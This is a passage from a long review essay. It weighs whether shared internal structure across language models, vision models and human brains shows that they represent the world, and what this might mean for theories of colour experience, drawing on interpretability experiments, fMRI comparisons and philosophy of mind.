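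These classifiers are also not fully independent of language. People chose the 1,000 categories and labelled the photographs, so human concepts shaped the training even though the labels were numbers. Murphy and Brostow then tested 14 vision models that had learned without labels, adding a simple classifier to each. The neighbour score between the vision models' directions and the language models' directions was 0.140, lower than the 0.174 obtained when the vision models' main layers had random weights. The same vision models' activations did align with the language models, with a score of 0.215.

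Vision models that learn without labels can therefore share similarity structure with language models without that structure affecting their outputs in the same way. Murphy and Brostow suggest that agreement in how the structure affects outputs requires training that runs all the way to a meaningful output, such as a word or a category. That makes such agreement weaker evidence about the world, because people supplied the words and categories. A video model that had learned without labels did agree with supervised video models in this way, but its outputs came from a larger classifier that its developers had trained on labelled actions.

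### How far the paper's own explanation goes

Murphy and Brostow partly explain why a rotation works so well by proving that two models' directions differ only by a rotation and a change of scale exactly when pushes of the same kind have proportional effects in both models. The proof clarifies what the rotation measures, but it doesn't explain why the effects should match. The models' rescaling of their vectors doesn't explain this either, because it fixes angles only within each model. When the researchers trained small image classifiers with a different operation in place of the rescaling, the rotation did at least as well relative to the free map. They note that this test is inconclusive, because the replacement also rules out stretching and shearing.

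They conjecture that a shared world produces the match, but none of their experiments tests this against the statistics reading, in which the match comes from the same regularities in human data. We would expect much the same results under either explanation, including the weak agreement with vision models that learned without labels.

### Which test the results pass

The interventions provide good evidence of causal sensitivity. A model's response to its own Jacobian directions is unsurprising, since the method selects them for their effect on its outputs. Directions from another model also work after a rotation fitted on different words, and this result is much more informative. It shows that at least some of the structure that models share affects what they do.

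The evidence is less clear for relations between states, which matter most for structural correspondence. Pushing a model's state towards "dog" also makes "puppy" more likely because the two directions are close together, so the geometry affects the output. But the model may never compare its "dog" state with its "puppy" state, just as a bee doesn't compare two dances. The capital-city experiment comes closer to showing that a model uses a relation, because adding the same vector works only for countries whose states are related to those of their capitals in the same way.

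Neither study passes the test of success relevance, which requires varying how well a model's internal structure matches an outside domain and finding that its performance at its own task varies accordingly. When the Qwen model calls a dog an elephant, the researchers' intervention has worked, but the model has failed at its own task.

An experiment by Chen and colleagues, which Williams discusses, comes closer to testing whether shared structure is used. They found directions in two language models that corresponded to latitude and longitude, then pushed the models' states for cities away from the correct coordinates. The models became significantly worse at naming the country each city is in. Pushing the states towards the correct coordinates helped only slightly.

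Williams raises two problems with treating this result as passing the test. First, both models had been trained only to predict text, so their answers should have been judged by how probable they were as text, not by whether they were true. Second, Chen and colleagues varied only the match with real geography. The same change may have disturbed a match with patterns in how people write about cities, and the models may use that match instead.

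Williams proposes varying the two matches separately. Text may associate Australia more strongly with Sydney than with Canberra, and Nigeria more strongly with Lagos than with Abuja. Researchers could adjust a layer so that its states fit the real capitals better, then adjust it to fit the word associations better, and compare the effects on performance. If the fit with the real capitals affects performance more, that would favour the world claim over a simple version of the statistics claim. To bear on convergence, the same result would have to hold in separately trained models.

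This test would not rule out a more sophisticated version of the statistics claim. "Canberra" may be less common than "Sydney" near the word "Australia", but it is presumably the usual word after "the capital of Australia is". A model that tracked this more specific pattern would also benefit from a better fit with the real capitals. To tell whether a model tracks the pattern or the fact, researchers need cases like the imagined move to Kraków, in which the world has changed but the text has not.

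## Comparisons of models with brains

Comparing a model with a brain looks like an easier way to find out what the model represents than waiting for the world to change before the text does. Most people accept that some states of the human brain stand for dogs, so if a network's states resemble those closely enough, they may stand for dogs too. Huh and colleagues mention agreement between models and brains only briefly, as further support for their hypothesis, but neuroscientists had been measuring it for years.

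In an early landmark paper from 2014, *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Daniel Yamins and colleagues compared networks with recordings from neurons in monkeys. The better a network was at recognising objects, the better it predicted the neurons' responses, even though it had not been trained on neural data.

### Predicting responses and comparing distances

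Most recent studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in people's brains. It gives a number for each voxel, a small cube of tissue containing a great many neurons.

The commonest way to compare a scan with a network is regression. Researchers show the same pictures to a person and a network. X is the table of the network's activations, with one row per picture, and Y is the matching table of voxel responses. The researchers look for the weights W that minimise

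‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The left term is the error in predicting the voxels from the activations. The right term penalises large weights, which makes W less likely to fit noise, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers then use W to predict the responses to new pictures, and the correlation between predicted and actual responses is the encoding score. Of the 25 recent fMRI studies that *Brain-Language Model Alignment* reviews, 22 used regression.

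Representational similarity analysis (RSA) correlates the distances between a brain region's responses to different pictures with the distances between a network layer's responses to the same pictures, so it needs no fitted weights.

These methods can give opposite results. Suppose a network represents four pictures, of a bright dog, a dark dog, a bright truck and a dark truck, with a brightness number (10 for bright, 0 for dark) and an animal number (1 for a dog, 0 for a truck). A voxel responds with 1 to the dogs and 0 to the trucks. Regression puts all the weight on the animal number and predicts the voxel's responses perfectly. But in the network, the two dogs are 10 apart, while the bright dog is only 1 from the bright truck. In the voxel, the dogs are 0 apart and each dog is 1 from each truck. Over all six pairs of pictures, the correlation between the network's distances and the voxel's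 is about −0.5.

Real networks have similar imbalances. *Representation Biases* describes how networks represent some features more strongly than others, for example because a feature is simpler or more common in the data, and warns that this may distort comparisons with brains. RSA can therefore miss a feature that a network represents weakly but uses constantly. Regression can find the weak feature, but it ignores how weak it is and anything in the network that the brain lacks. Neither method examines how the brain or the network then uses the activity.

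### What makes a vision model resemble a brain

Ready-made models differ in size, design and data all at once, so researchers can't easily tell why some match the brain better than others. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues therefore trained eight versions of the vision model DINOv3 from scratch for *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025). They compared these with fMRI scans of eight people who had each looked at about 10,000 photographs of everyday scenes, and with magnetic recordings from four other people, which show the timing of brain activity more precisely.

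Training raised the main model's average encoding score from 0.03 to 0.09, and the best voxel reached 0.45. Increasing model size from 21 million to 1.1 billion parameters had a smaller effect, raising the final average from 0.096 to 0.107, mostly because of gains in regions far from the early visual areas.

The comparison of training images is the most relevant to content. Raugel and colleagues trained three copies of the same model on 10 million images each. One copy learned from everyday photographs, including Instagram posts and street views, another from satellite images and the third from microscope images of cells. All three came to resemble the brain more as they learned, so some of the match depends on regularities that all three kinds of image share. But the copy trained on everyday photographs matched the brain best, even in V1, the first area of the cortex to process vision.

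Someone who attributes convergence to shared statistics in the data would expect models and brains to have similar representations, since people's brains also learned from streets, rooms and faces seen from about eye level. Brains depend less on the internet than another network would, and they also draw on touch and movement, but they still share much of the point of view of the photographs used to train the models.

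Raugel and colleagues also tracked how the match between model and brain changed during training. The model reached half its final score after about 2% of its training, and it matched early visual areas sooner than the prefrontal cortex. The regions it matched last tend to be those that expand most between infancy and adulthood. This parallel with brain development may simply reflect the fact that any system that builds complex features out of simple ones has to learn the simple ones early.

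In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) asked whether the features that networks share with brains are the ones that nearly all networks learn. They examined more than 200,000 dimensions, or independent directions of variation, from networks with different starting weights, designs and training tasks. They measured how well each dimension could be predicted from other networks' activations and, separately, from eight people's brain responses to 872 photographs. Because the second measure predicts the model from the brain, a dimension that the brain lacks gets a low score instead of going unnoticed.

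Most dimensions scored near zero on both measures. The few that many networks shared were also the ones brain responses predicted best, with rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.68 between the two scores. This is partly because shared dimensions tend to account for much of a network's variation. When Chen and Bonner controlled for that, the correlations fell to between 0.29 and 0.40.

They then repeated an ordinary RSA after reducing each network to its five most widely shared dimensions. Agreement with the brain did not generally fall, and on average it rose slightly. In a late layer, the 100 most shared dimensions grouped photographs of people, sports, animals and food, so they captured more than brightness and edges. But if five dimensions produce the same score as hundreds, we can learn very little from the score about the other dimensions, which may include those that distinguish a dog from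 a horse in poor light.

Chen and Bonner end with two possible explanations for the dimensions that networks and brains share. Networks and brains may both encode the statistics of natural images efficiently, or they may both represent the objects, materials and lighting that produce those images. These are nearly the statistics reading and the world reading, and their data don't distinguish between them. The trained networks in the main comparisons had all learned from photographs, so under either explanation we would expect them to share dimensions with a brain that sees similar scenes.

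### Captions and the visual cortex

Models of text also match activity in the visual cortex, which is more surprising. Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues (2025), in *High-level visual representations in the human brain*, used the same collection of scans as the studies above. Each photograph had captions by five people. The researchers passed the captions through MPNet, a language model that turns a sentence into a single vector, and averaged the five vectors. The averages matched activity across the higher visual areas on both regression and RSA. The researchers also predicted caption vectors from scans and looked up the nearest match to each among 3.1 million other captions. They report that the matches described the photographs remarkably accurately.

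The full captions matched the brain better than a list of the objects in each photograph, the average of the vectors for a caption's separate words, or, in nearly every region, the caption's nouns alone. The match therefore depends on how the model combines the words. It doesn't depend much on their order, because vectors for scrambled captions had a correlation of 0.91 with the originals. Scrambling reduced the match between vision models and language models that predict the next word far more when He and colleagues compared them.

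Doerig and colleagues then trained vision networks to produce the caption vectors from the photographs. The networks were trained on only about 48,000 images, yet in two of three groups of visual areas they matched the brain better than all 13 established vision models in the comparison. They also did better than networks of the same design that were trained on the same images to name object categories, and better than the caption vectors themselves. The visual cortex appears to represent much of what people put into captions, along with visual detail that they leave out.

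This is good evidence of shared structure, but the captions and the brains are not independent. People with ordinary visual systems wrote the captions, so their captions already reflect what human vision picks out. MPNet had also been trained further on captions from the same image collection, to give similar vectors to different descriptions of one scene. The people in the scanner were trying to remember whether they had seen each photograph before, and Doerig and colleagues acknowledge that some may have been silently describing the pictures. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) reports that machine-written captions often predict brain responses better than human-written ones, so the match does not require a human writer for each photograph.

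With other language models, the match is mostly limited to a small part of the brain. In *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization*, Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla (2026) used RSA to compare these scans with 17 vision models and 14 language models that predict the next word. They also measured how far people's brains agreed with one another. The more people's brains agreed in a region, the better the vision models matched it, and a simple curve relating the two measures accounted for 94% of the variation between regions. The language models mainly matched the lateral occipitotemporal cortex, an area on the side of the brain that helps people perceive bodies and social scenes, and they matched it better than the vision models did. Their scores were near zero or negative in the early visual areas and on the underside of the brain.

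Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla suggest that the training objective explains the difference from earlier results, because a model like MPNet learns to group similar descriptions and a model trained only to predict the next word doesn't. If they are right, capable language models don't come to arrange their representations as brains do just by getting good at language. But the negative scores don't show that the models lack the relevant information, as the example of the bright and dark dogs illustrates.

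The agreement in the lateral area also seems quite coarse. A language model's score at its first layer almost completely predicted the level it reached in later layers, with a correlation of 0.97, so much of the match may come from which words the caption contains. Removing a single dimension, which mostly separated photographs with people or animals from photographs without, cut the agreement between people's brains by 30% in the lateral area, compared with 8% in early visual areas. When Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla used a different dataset, with pictures of single objects and few social scenes, the lateral area no longer stood out, so a score for similarity to the brain depends a good deal on the pictures.

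### Bigger models and the language areas

Studies of people reading or listening to stories have often found that larger language models match the brain better. In the 2023 study that discussed Newman's objection, Li and colleagues tried to work out from a brain scan which word of a Harry Potter story someone was reading. At best, the right word was among the ten nearest in the language model's space about 25% of the time, compared with about 6% for an older kind of word vector and less than 1% by chance.

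Blood flow changes slowly, so Li and colleagues estimated the response to each word by averaging scans from the seconds around it. This could inflate the match, because neighbouring words in a story get similar brain vectors even if the brain distinguishes them sharply, and neighbouring words are often related in meaning.

Size also complicates regression, because a wider model offers more numbers to combine. The review *Brain-Language Model Alignment* describes a study by Lin and colleagues that compared trained models with untrained models of the same width and design. Once they controlled for width, the benefit of scale shrank or even reversed. The review also covers research in which a model trained on 100 million words, about as many as a child might encounter, matched brains nearly as well as the best models trained on billions of words. The review nonetheless concludes that the evidence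 supports the platonic representation hypothesis. That seems generous, since the hypothesis predicts that the match should keep growing as models improve.

*Vision-Language Models Align with Human Neural Representations in Concept Processing* (2024), a study using representational similarity analysis, gives another reason for doubt. The old GloVe word vectors matched the brain's language network better than any of the more powerful text-only models tested. Even the best model of any kind reached a correlation of only 0.10 with that network.

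### Why a good match can mislead

In ordinary photographs, nearly everything shaped like a dog also has fur. A network that sorts pictures by texture and a brain that sorts them by shape will therefore produce much the same table of distances between pictures, and regression will predict one system's responses from the other's quite well. This could happen in practice because standard vision networks rely more on texture than people do. Only unusual pictures, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, would distinguish the two.

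Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam (2021), in *Limits to visual representational correspondence*, tested 14 vision networks on real and artificial objects. Some networks fully captured the brain's lower-level visual representation of real objects. None fully captured its higher-level representation of real objects, or its representation of artificial objects at either level. The same brain circuits handle both kinds of object, so a network that matched the brain on real objects because it worked as those circuits do should also have matched it on artificial ones.

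A more direct test is to find different stimuli that a network represents almost identically. Jenelle Feather and colleagues did this in 2023 for models of vision and hearing. They started with a natural image or sound and adjusted noise until it produced nearly the same activity at a chosen stage of the network. When they matched activity at a late stage, people often couldn't recognise the result at all. Such a network may classify natural photographs well and still group a picture of a dog with an image that looks like static to people.

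Human similarity judgments also suggest that vision models have not fully converged on the way people represent objects. In a common test, someone sees three objects and picks the odd one out. Because people sometimes disagree, the best possible score for predicting their choices is about 67%, against 33% for guessing. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* reports that further training to imitate human judgments improved existing vision models by 21% to 74% relative to where they started. The models would have improved much less if they had already converged on the human arrangement.

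Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* that such differences are the important evidence. The differences between species are systematic, whereas they should look like random error if all good systems were approaching one best representation of the world. Bees, for example, see ultraviolet patterns on flowers but don't see red. This is useful for a bee, and a bigger brain and more data would not give it human vision. Bosch and colleagues therefore expect systems to agree where their bodies, surroundings and goals impose similar demands, and to differ elsewhere without any of them being wrong. Two of them also worked on the caption study, so they do not doubt the matches themselves.

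Their proposal explains partial agreement better than convergence on a single optimum does, but it is less clear whether it supports or undermines the case for determinate content. Two systems under similar demands might both represent solid obstacles because both need to avoid them, or they might both respond to a cue that usually accompanies obstacles.

### Whether the brain's content is determinate

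Suppose a network's state closely matches a brain state that stands for dogs. We can only conclude that the network's state also stands for dogs if the brain state has determinate content and the match preserves whatever gives it that content.

Egan doubts that brain states have determinate content of this kind. Her main example is David Marr's theory of vision, in which an early filter calculates how sharply light intensity changes across the image on the retina. In her view, the mathematical function it computes defines the filter, so the same filter could be part of an auditory system. Theorists say that its outputs help the brain to represent edges because they want to explain how an animal sees its surroundings. But the relevant states also respond to shadows and changes in surface colour, and no physical relation singles out one of these as the content. If the causes are too varied,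 a theorist may prefer to say that the state represents a discontinuity in the image. Egan calls such descriptions an "intentional gloss", a helpful commentary on the theory that isn't part of it.

Egan imagines a visual mechanism, Visua, whose states vary with the edges of objects on Earth. An exact duplicate exists on another planet, where light behaves differently, so the same states vary with shadows. Tracking shadows helps the creatures there find their way around. A textbook for Earth would say that the mechanism represents edges, and a textbook for the other planet would say that it represents shadows. A textbook for both planets could say that it represents "edgedows", a property that covers both, and would be no less scientific.

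Egan can still explain mistakes. If someone in dim light takes a shadow for the edge of a step, the mechanism has misrepresented the shadow relative to the task of seeing what is there. But the task comes from what the theorist set out to explain. On this view, a network that matched the mechanism would have no content to inherit, and researchers would describe the network's states in whatever way best explained what it does.

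Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, replies by citing a study of face recognition in macaque monkeys by Le Chang and Doris Tsao. Chang and Tsao marked the positions of facial features by hand on 200 photographs. From these they derived 25 numbers that describe a face's shape, such as one that combines hairline, face width and eye height. Another 25 numbers describe its appearance apart from shape, including skin texture and colour. They then recorded from individual cells while the monkeys viewed faces that software had generated from random values of all 50 numbers.

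Each cell's response was roughly a weighted sum of the 50 numbers:

response = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + a₅₀f₅₀

Here f describes the face and a contains the cell's weights. With one number for shape and one for appearance, a face might be (3, 2). A cell with weights (1, 0) would respond with 3 and track shape, while a cell with weights (0, 1) would respond with 2 and track appearance. Cells that track shape are more common in one part of the monkey's face-processing system, and cells that track appearance are more common in another.

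Heemskerk argues that both kinds of cell compute the same function, a weighted sum, so Chang and Tsao must be telling them apart by what they represent. One could object that sums with different weights are different functions, but Heemskerk answers that the weights are arbitrary numbers until someone explains that they stand for responses to shape or to appearance. This probably won't persuade Egan, because her account of a scientific theory already includes facts about which outside properties a state reliably varies with. She can accept that some cells' responses vary with shape and deny that this gives the cells content.

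Heemskerk's stronger point is that a system can represent only what it can register and use. Faces usually come with hands, but a cell that carries no information about hands can't represent them. The philosopher Karen Neander made a similar point about Goodman's "grue". Grue depends on the date as well as the colour, so a system would need a clock as well as colour detectors to detect it. A vision model with no clock therefore has states for green and not for grue, even if every emerald in its training data was both. The later parts of the system also limit what it can represent. If a cell fires faster for blue than for green but no other cell can respond to the difference, that difference plays no part in what the system represents.

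These limits rule out many rivals, and they apply to networks as well as brains, but they leave less content than one might hope. Heemskerk accepts that the cells represent shape only in Chang and Tsao's technical sense, and that describing them as representing *faces* is a gloss. The same reasoning applied to a "dog" state that can't distinguish dogs from dimly lit horses would favour a content like *dog-like outline*. The response to the horse would then be correct, so the more precise content would remove the error we wanted to explain. It is also unclear whether the cells represent the shape of a face or of a picture, since the monkeys were looking at pictures.

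### What the match would have to preserve

Even if some brain states have determinate content, a network could match them perfectly and have different content. Egan's two mechanisms are duplicates, so any comparison of their responses to the same inputs would give a perfect score, yet one helps its owner find edges and the other helps its owner find shadows. Someone who disagrees with Egan and thinks a state's content depends on its function or surroundings has even more reason to say that the contents differ.

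The usual scores also leave out the limits that Heemskerk relies on. Raugel and colleagues define a representation as "linearly readable information", but in regression the researchers do the reading, using weights they fitted for the purpose. Heemskerk cites neuroscientists who raise this worry about brains. In one study, only some of the information that researchers could extract from brain activity was related to what people then did. A network's activations may likewise contain the information needed to predict a person's "dog" response even though no later layer of the network uses it.

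The noise patterns made by Feather and colleagues show that networks and people can also differ in the limits on what they register. If a late state of a network responds the same way to a photograph of a dog and to something people see as static, it cannot have quite the same content as a human state that distinguishes the two, at least on Heemskerk's account. The network state's encoding score on ordinary photographs might still be excellent.

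A more informative comparison would follow a mistake through to its correction. Suppose a person in a scanner watches a video of an animal coming out of the dark, takes it for a dog and then realises that it is a horse. Researchers could look for brain activity that at first resembles the response to dogs and then changes, and check whether later regions undo the effects of the early response. They could run the same video through a network that processes many frames and check whether its states go through the same revision. A match would be evidence that both systems use a state in similar ways, including how they treat it as mistaken, which an average over thousands of clear photographs can't show. The network's states would still get their function from its own training, so a theory that ties content to history would need a separate argument that this training gave them the function of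 tracking dogs.

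## From shared structure to claims about experience

The uncertainty over whether a brain state stands for a dog or only for a dog-like outline matters more if content also determines what experiences are like. Representationalism about experience is the view that it does. When someone looks at a ripe tomato, their experience represents the tomato as red, and on this view the redness they notice is just the colour the experience represents the tomato as having. Someone who hallucinates a similar tomato represents the same redness, so the two experiences can be alike even though there is no tomato in the second case.

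The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Representational Theories of Consciousness* (2000) presents the view as the solution to a puzzle. After a red flash, a person may see a green after-image, though nothing in the room or in the person's brain is green. Representationalists say the experience represents a green blob that doesn't exist, much as a story can be about a winged horse. On this account, the after-image doesn't require a green thing that isn't physical.

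The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Representation* explains that the main argument for the view appeals to the transparency of experience. If you try to attend to your experience of a clear sky, you seem to find only the blueness of the sky. If that blueness belonged to the experience, our perceptions would be wrong on a massive scale. Opponents accept this risk or deny that there is one, and hold that what an experience is like is an intrinsic property of the experience.

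Hardly anyone thinks representation alone is enough for experience. A message in Morse code can represent red without anyone seeing red. Representationalists such as Fred Dretske, Michael Tye and William Lycan therefore require representation of the right kind, for example by a sensory system or by a state with a certain functional role. A network state that definitely represented red would still have to meet this requirement.

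### How indeterminate content threatens experience

If content determines what an experience is like, and nothing settles whether a state represents red or green, then nothing settles whether the experience is like seeing red or like seeing green. Yet a tomato surely looks some definite way to the person seeing it. Representationalists therefore need to explain why a brain state represents one color rather than the other. Dretske and Tye both explain this by what the state has the function of indicating, so they face the same difficulty that the frog and its flies pose for other functional theories.

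The threat from indeterminacy arises only where the rival contents would make a difference to the experience. A dog might look exactly the same to someone whether their experience represents a dog or a dog-shaped surface. Philosophers disagree about whether colour experiences represent properties of surfaces, dispositions to cause experiences, or properties that nothing has, but this disagreement doesn't show that the content is indeterminate, since one of these answers could be correct for everybody.

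Egan's account of content makes the problem harder. If what a state represents depends partly on what a theorist wants to explain, then representationalism implies that what an experience is like also depends partly on what the theorist wants to explain, which is difficult to believe. Someone who agrees with Egan probably has more reason to give up representationalism than to doubt that tomatoes look a definite way.

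To remove the threat, evidence of convergence would have to show that separate systems arrive at states with the same content, including in cases where the rival contents apply to different things. It would also have to show that whatever gives those states their content also operates in human brains. Finding more matching kernels would not be enough, because a single kernel fits several contents.

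### Qualities as places in a space

Another family of theories, based on quality spaces, depends less on what states stand for. A quality space is an arrangement of the qualities of one sense, such as colours or tastes, in which similar qualities are close together. Clark argues in *A Theory of Sentience* (2000) that a quality's place in this space makes it the quality it is. Orange, for example, is the colour midway between red and yellow, and is more like either of them than like turquoise. The theory also defines red, yellow and turquoise by their similarities to other colours, so it has to define all the colours together.

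Clark deliberately leaves lights and surfaces out of these definitions. People with normal colour vision can all find a green that is neither bluish nor yellowish, but they reliably pick different samples. One person's choice may look bluish to another, so no single sample is that green for everyone. They do share the pattern of relations. Clark compares this to anatomy, where we recognise a thigh bone by how it connects to the rest of the skeleton, because no two have exactly the same shape.

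One might object that orange seems to have a character of its own, apart from its relations to other colours. Clark replies that the weight of a bag of groceries also seems to belong to the bag alone, but depends on the Earth. A 1948 experiment by Hans Wallach shows that an apparently intrinsic quality can depend on relations. The shade of grey that people saw in a disc of light depended on the ratio between the disc's brightness and that of its surround. One disc could reflect up to ten times as much light as another and still look the same grey. But the experiment supports Clark's theory only indirectly, because it involves relations between amounts of light in a scene, whereas the theory needs relations of similarity between qualities.

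Rosenthal (2025), in *Objective foundations for the study of mental qualities*, builds the space from what people can tell apart. Researchers would start with one colour and change it by the smallest amount a person can detect, then repeat this in every direction. The fewer steps there are between two colours, the more similar they are. If there were 10 steps from red to orange and 25 from red to yellow, red would be more similar to orange than to yellow. Rosenthal prefers this to asking people how similar their experiences are, partly because people match colours more slowly and less accurately when they try to match their experiences than when they match the objects.

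On either theory, if two systems have colour qualities arranged in the same way, they have the same qualities, so shared structure could matter even if we never settled what the states stand for. Kawakita and colleagues matched different people's colour judgments without using labels, and concluded that one person's red is another's "from a structural perspective". On Clark's view, nothing other than structure could show that the reds differ.

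Others think we can learn less from this kind of structure. In *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?*, Hendren, Grasso and colleagues (2026) defend integrated information theory, which explains each experience by the causal structure of the system that has it. They hold that an experience has a structure of its own, apart from its relations to other experiences. On their view, two experiences must have matching relations to be the same, but matching relations are not direct evidence that they are.

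Rosenthal's theory also involves representation, because each quality represents the property at the corresponding place in the space of stimuli. *Rosenthal's Representationalism* (2022) examines whether this view, together with his theory of consciousness, amounts to a form of representationalism.

### Exchanging red and green

John Locke imagined that violets might look to one person as marigolds look to another. Since both people would have learned to call violets "blue" and marigolds "yellow", Locke thought nobody could discover the difference. Whether he was right depends on the shape of colour space.

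Suppose red is at (1, 0), green at (−1, 0), yellow at (0, 1) and blue at (0, −1). Changing the sign of every first coordinate exchanges red and green but leaves all the distances between points the same. Someone who knew only the distances could not tell which of the two points was red. If yellow were instead at (0.2, 1), it would be about 1.28 from red and 1.56 from green, so exchanging red and green would change their distances from yellow.

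Human colour space seems to be irregular in many ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia* describes how Locke's exchange would fail. The most vivid yellows are lighter than the most vivid blues, so someone with inverted experiences would judge that vivid "blue" things were lighter than vivid "yellow" ones. The psychologist Stephen Palmer identified three exchanges that avoid this problem: red with green, yellow with blue together with white and black, and all of these at once. Other irregularities, including some that Clark and *Explaining Colour Phenomenology* describe, make trouble for these exchanges and for others:

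| Irregularity | Exchange it would expose |
|---|---|
| On the Munsell colour circle, red is twice as far from blue as green is | Red with green |
| Dark yellow looks brown, but dark blue still looks blue | Yellow with blue |
| Red and yellow seem warm, and green and blue seem cool | Red with green, or yellow with blue |
| As light increases at dawn, reds and greens appear before yellows and blues | Red with yellow and green with blue |

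Some of these differences are less convincing than others. People may have learned to think of red as warm from fire, for instance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inverted Qualia* also points out that such an exchange is detectable only in principle. The resulting differences in behaviour might be extremely subtle, so we may not be able to tell whether anyone's colours are inverted. Still, there is a good case that human colour space has no perfect symmetry.

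Defenders of inversion reply that the human case isn't decisive. Sydney Shoemaker imagines someone who sees only black, white and grey, for whom exchanging light and dark might preserve every relation. Ned Block imagines creatures whose colour space is symmetrical. David Hilbert and Mark Kalderon answer that every possible quality space must be asymmetrical, which is a much stronger claim than the facts about human vision support.

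Rosenthal argues that in a symmetrical space, the qualities on one side would be identical with those on the other, so the space would fold over on itself. This seems wrong if the person can still tell red from green when the two colours are side by side. By Rosenthal's own test, telling them apart requires two different qualities. The distances would show that there are two, but not which is red. Rosenthal could use the stimuli to decide, because in his theory each quality enables a person to distinguish particular stimuli from their neighbours. Clark can't use this answer because he left stimuli out of his definitions.

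Some representationalists can also appeal to things outside the person. *An externalist approach to understanding color experience* (1999) objects that, even if colour space is symmetrical, Palmer's support for undetectable exchanges assumes that experience depends only on what is inside a person. If experience depends partly on the colours of things, structure alone doesn't have to determine that an experience is of red. But we would still have to explain why a state represents red in particular.

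For networks, it matters how detailed the agreement with human colour space is. The irregularities in human colour space are fairly fine details, and the colour layouts that researchers have recovered from text and images are mostly rough. A network could share the broad arrangement of human colours without the details that rule out swapping red and green.

### Goldstein and Levinstein on colour

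In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They argue that the models' internal states meet five conditions that philosophers have placed on representation: the states carry information about the world, affect what the system does, take part in recognisable reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from a process of selection.

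Goldstein and Levinstein's evidence for the structural condition includes the colour layouts in text models and GPT-3's success with rotated colour spaces. They then connect this condition with experience, explaining that some representationalists try to identify a special kind of content that experiences have. They describe Rosenthal as suggesting that colour experiences form a pattern of similarities that matches a pattern in what the experiences represent. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models may satisfy this condition on colour representation, but not that the models experience colour.

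They also acknowledge that structure alone may not settle what a state refers to, and propose combining it with other conditions. This seems sensible, but whether the state refers to colours or to the ways people write about them then depends on those other conditions.

Their example of what colour experiences might match, wavelength, illustrates the difficulty. *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context* (2024) points out that wavelengths form a line while human colour space is circular. Red and violet are at opposite ends of the visible spectrum yet look fairly similar, and many purples don't occur in the spectrum at all. A model with a human-like arrangement of colours would therefore match wavelength rather badly. It would better match how colours look to people, which is also what people write about.

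The version of the theory that Rosenthal defends in 2025 would be harder to apply to a text-only model. That version starts from which stimuli a system can tell apart, and the model's only stimuli are text. The colour codes FF0000 and FE0000 are easy to distinguish as strings, although few people could distinguish the two reds on a screen. A space built from the smallest differences a model can detect in its inputs might look nothing like human colour space, even if the model's answers about colour similarity closely matched people's answers.

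### Which experience, and whether there is any

The main objection to inferring experience from structure is that the structure is easy to find in things few people consider conscious. Image encoders have something like it, and so do tables that count how often words or coloured pixels occur together. A book of paint samples can have it too, if the printer puts similar colours next to each other. If a system without experience is about as likely to have a colour layout as a system with it, finding the layout barely changes the odds that the system has experiences.

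Greater precision wouldn't answer this objection. *Can qualia be geometric?* describes a simulation in which colour information spreads through a map of the connections in human brains. For new colours, the resulting arrangement matched CIEDE2000, a standard formula for how different two colours look, with a score of 0.919. Distances in the CIELAB colour space score 0.923 without any simulated brain. The paper leaves open how its arrangement relates to subjective experience.

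The same difficulty arises with people, who do have experiences. Bosten and Franklin (2025), in *Do color similarity judgments vary with age*, criticise a study that compared the "qualia structures" of children and adults. They point out that basic colour signals can explain the pattern of people's similarity judgments quite well. The visual system represents colour at many stages, from the cells in the eye to the cortex, and a change at any stage could affect the judgments. They conclude that these tasks can't isolate the processes specific to colour experience.

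Defenders of quality spaces can accept all of this. They can say that if a system is conscious, structure settles which quality its state has, without claiming that structure makes the system conscious. Rosenthal explicitly separates the two questions. People can sometimes identify a stimulus well above chance while denying that they saw anything, and Rosenthal takes this as evidence that mental qualities can occur unconsciously. On this account, a perception is conscious because the person is aware of perceiving. If a network used a state to discriminate in the right way, that state could then have the quality of red without the network experiencing red.

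Many philosophers would reject that last possibility. According to Rosenthal's *Qualities and Consciousness*, the most widely accepted view is that consciousness is built into every mental quality, so an unconscious system couldn't have qualities at all. But someone who holds this view can still accept that, if a system were conscious, structure would settle which qualities it had.

The conditional claim leaves open whether a neural network is conscious and which layer's structure would determine its experience. The choice of layer matters because similarity structure can change from one layer to the next. Even if researchers knew that a network was conscious, they would need a theory of consciousness to choose the layer before they could use its structure to identify the quality of the experience.

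The other gap is between seeing a colour and thinking about it. *Out of sight but not out of mind* (1999) argues that the nature of colour experience depends on relations outside colour space as well as inside it. Someone blind from birth could learn from conversation that orange is between red and yellow, and that turquoise is far from both. Their conscious thoughts about colours might have much the same structure as a sighted person's experiences, but the blind person would not be seeing colours. Even if a language model were conscious, it could likewise be thinking about colours without seeing them.
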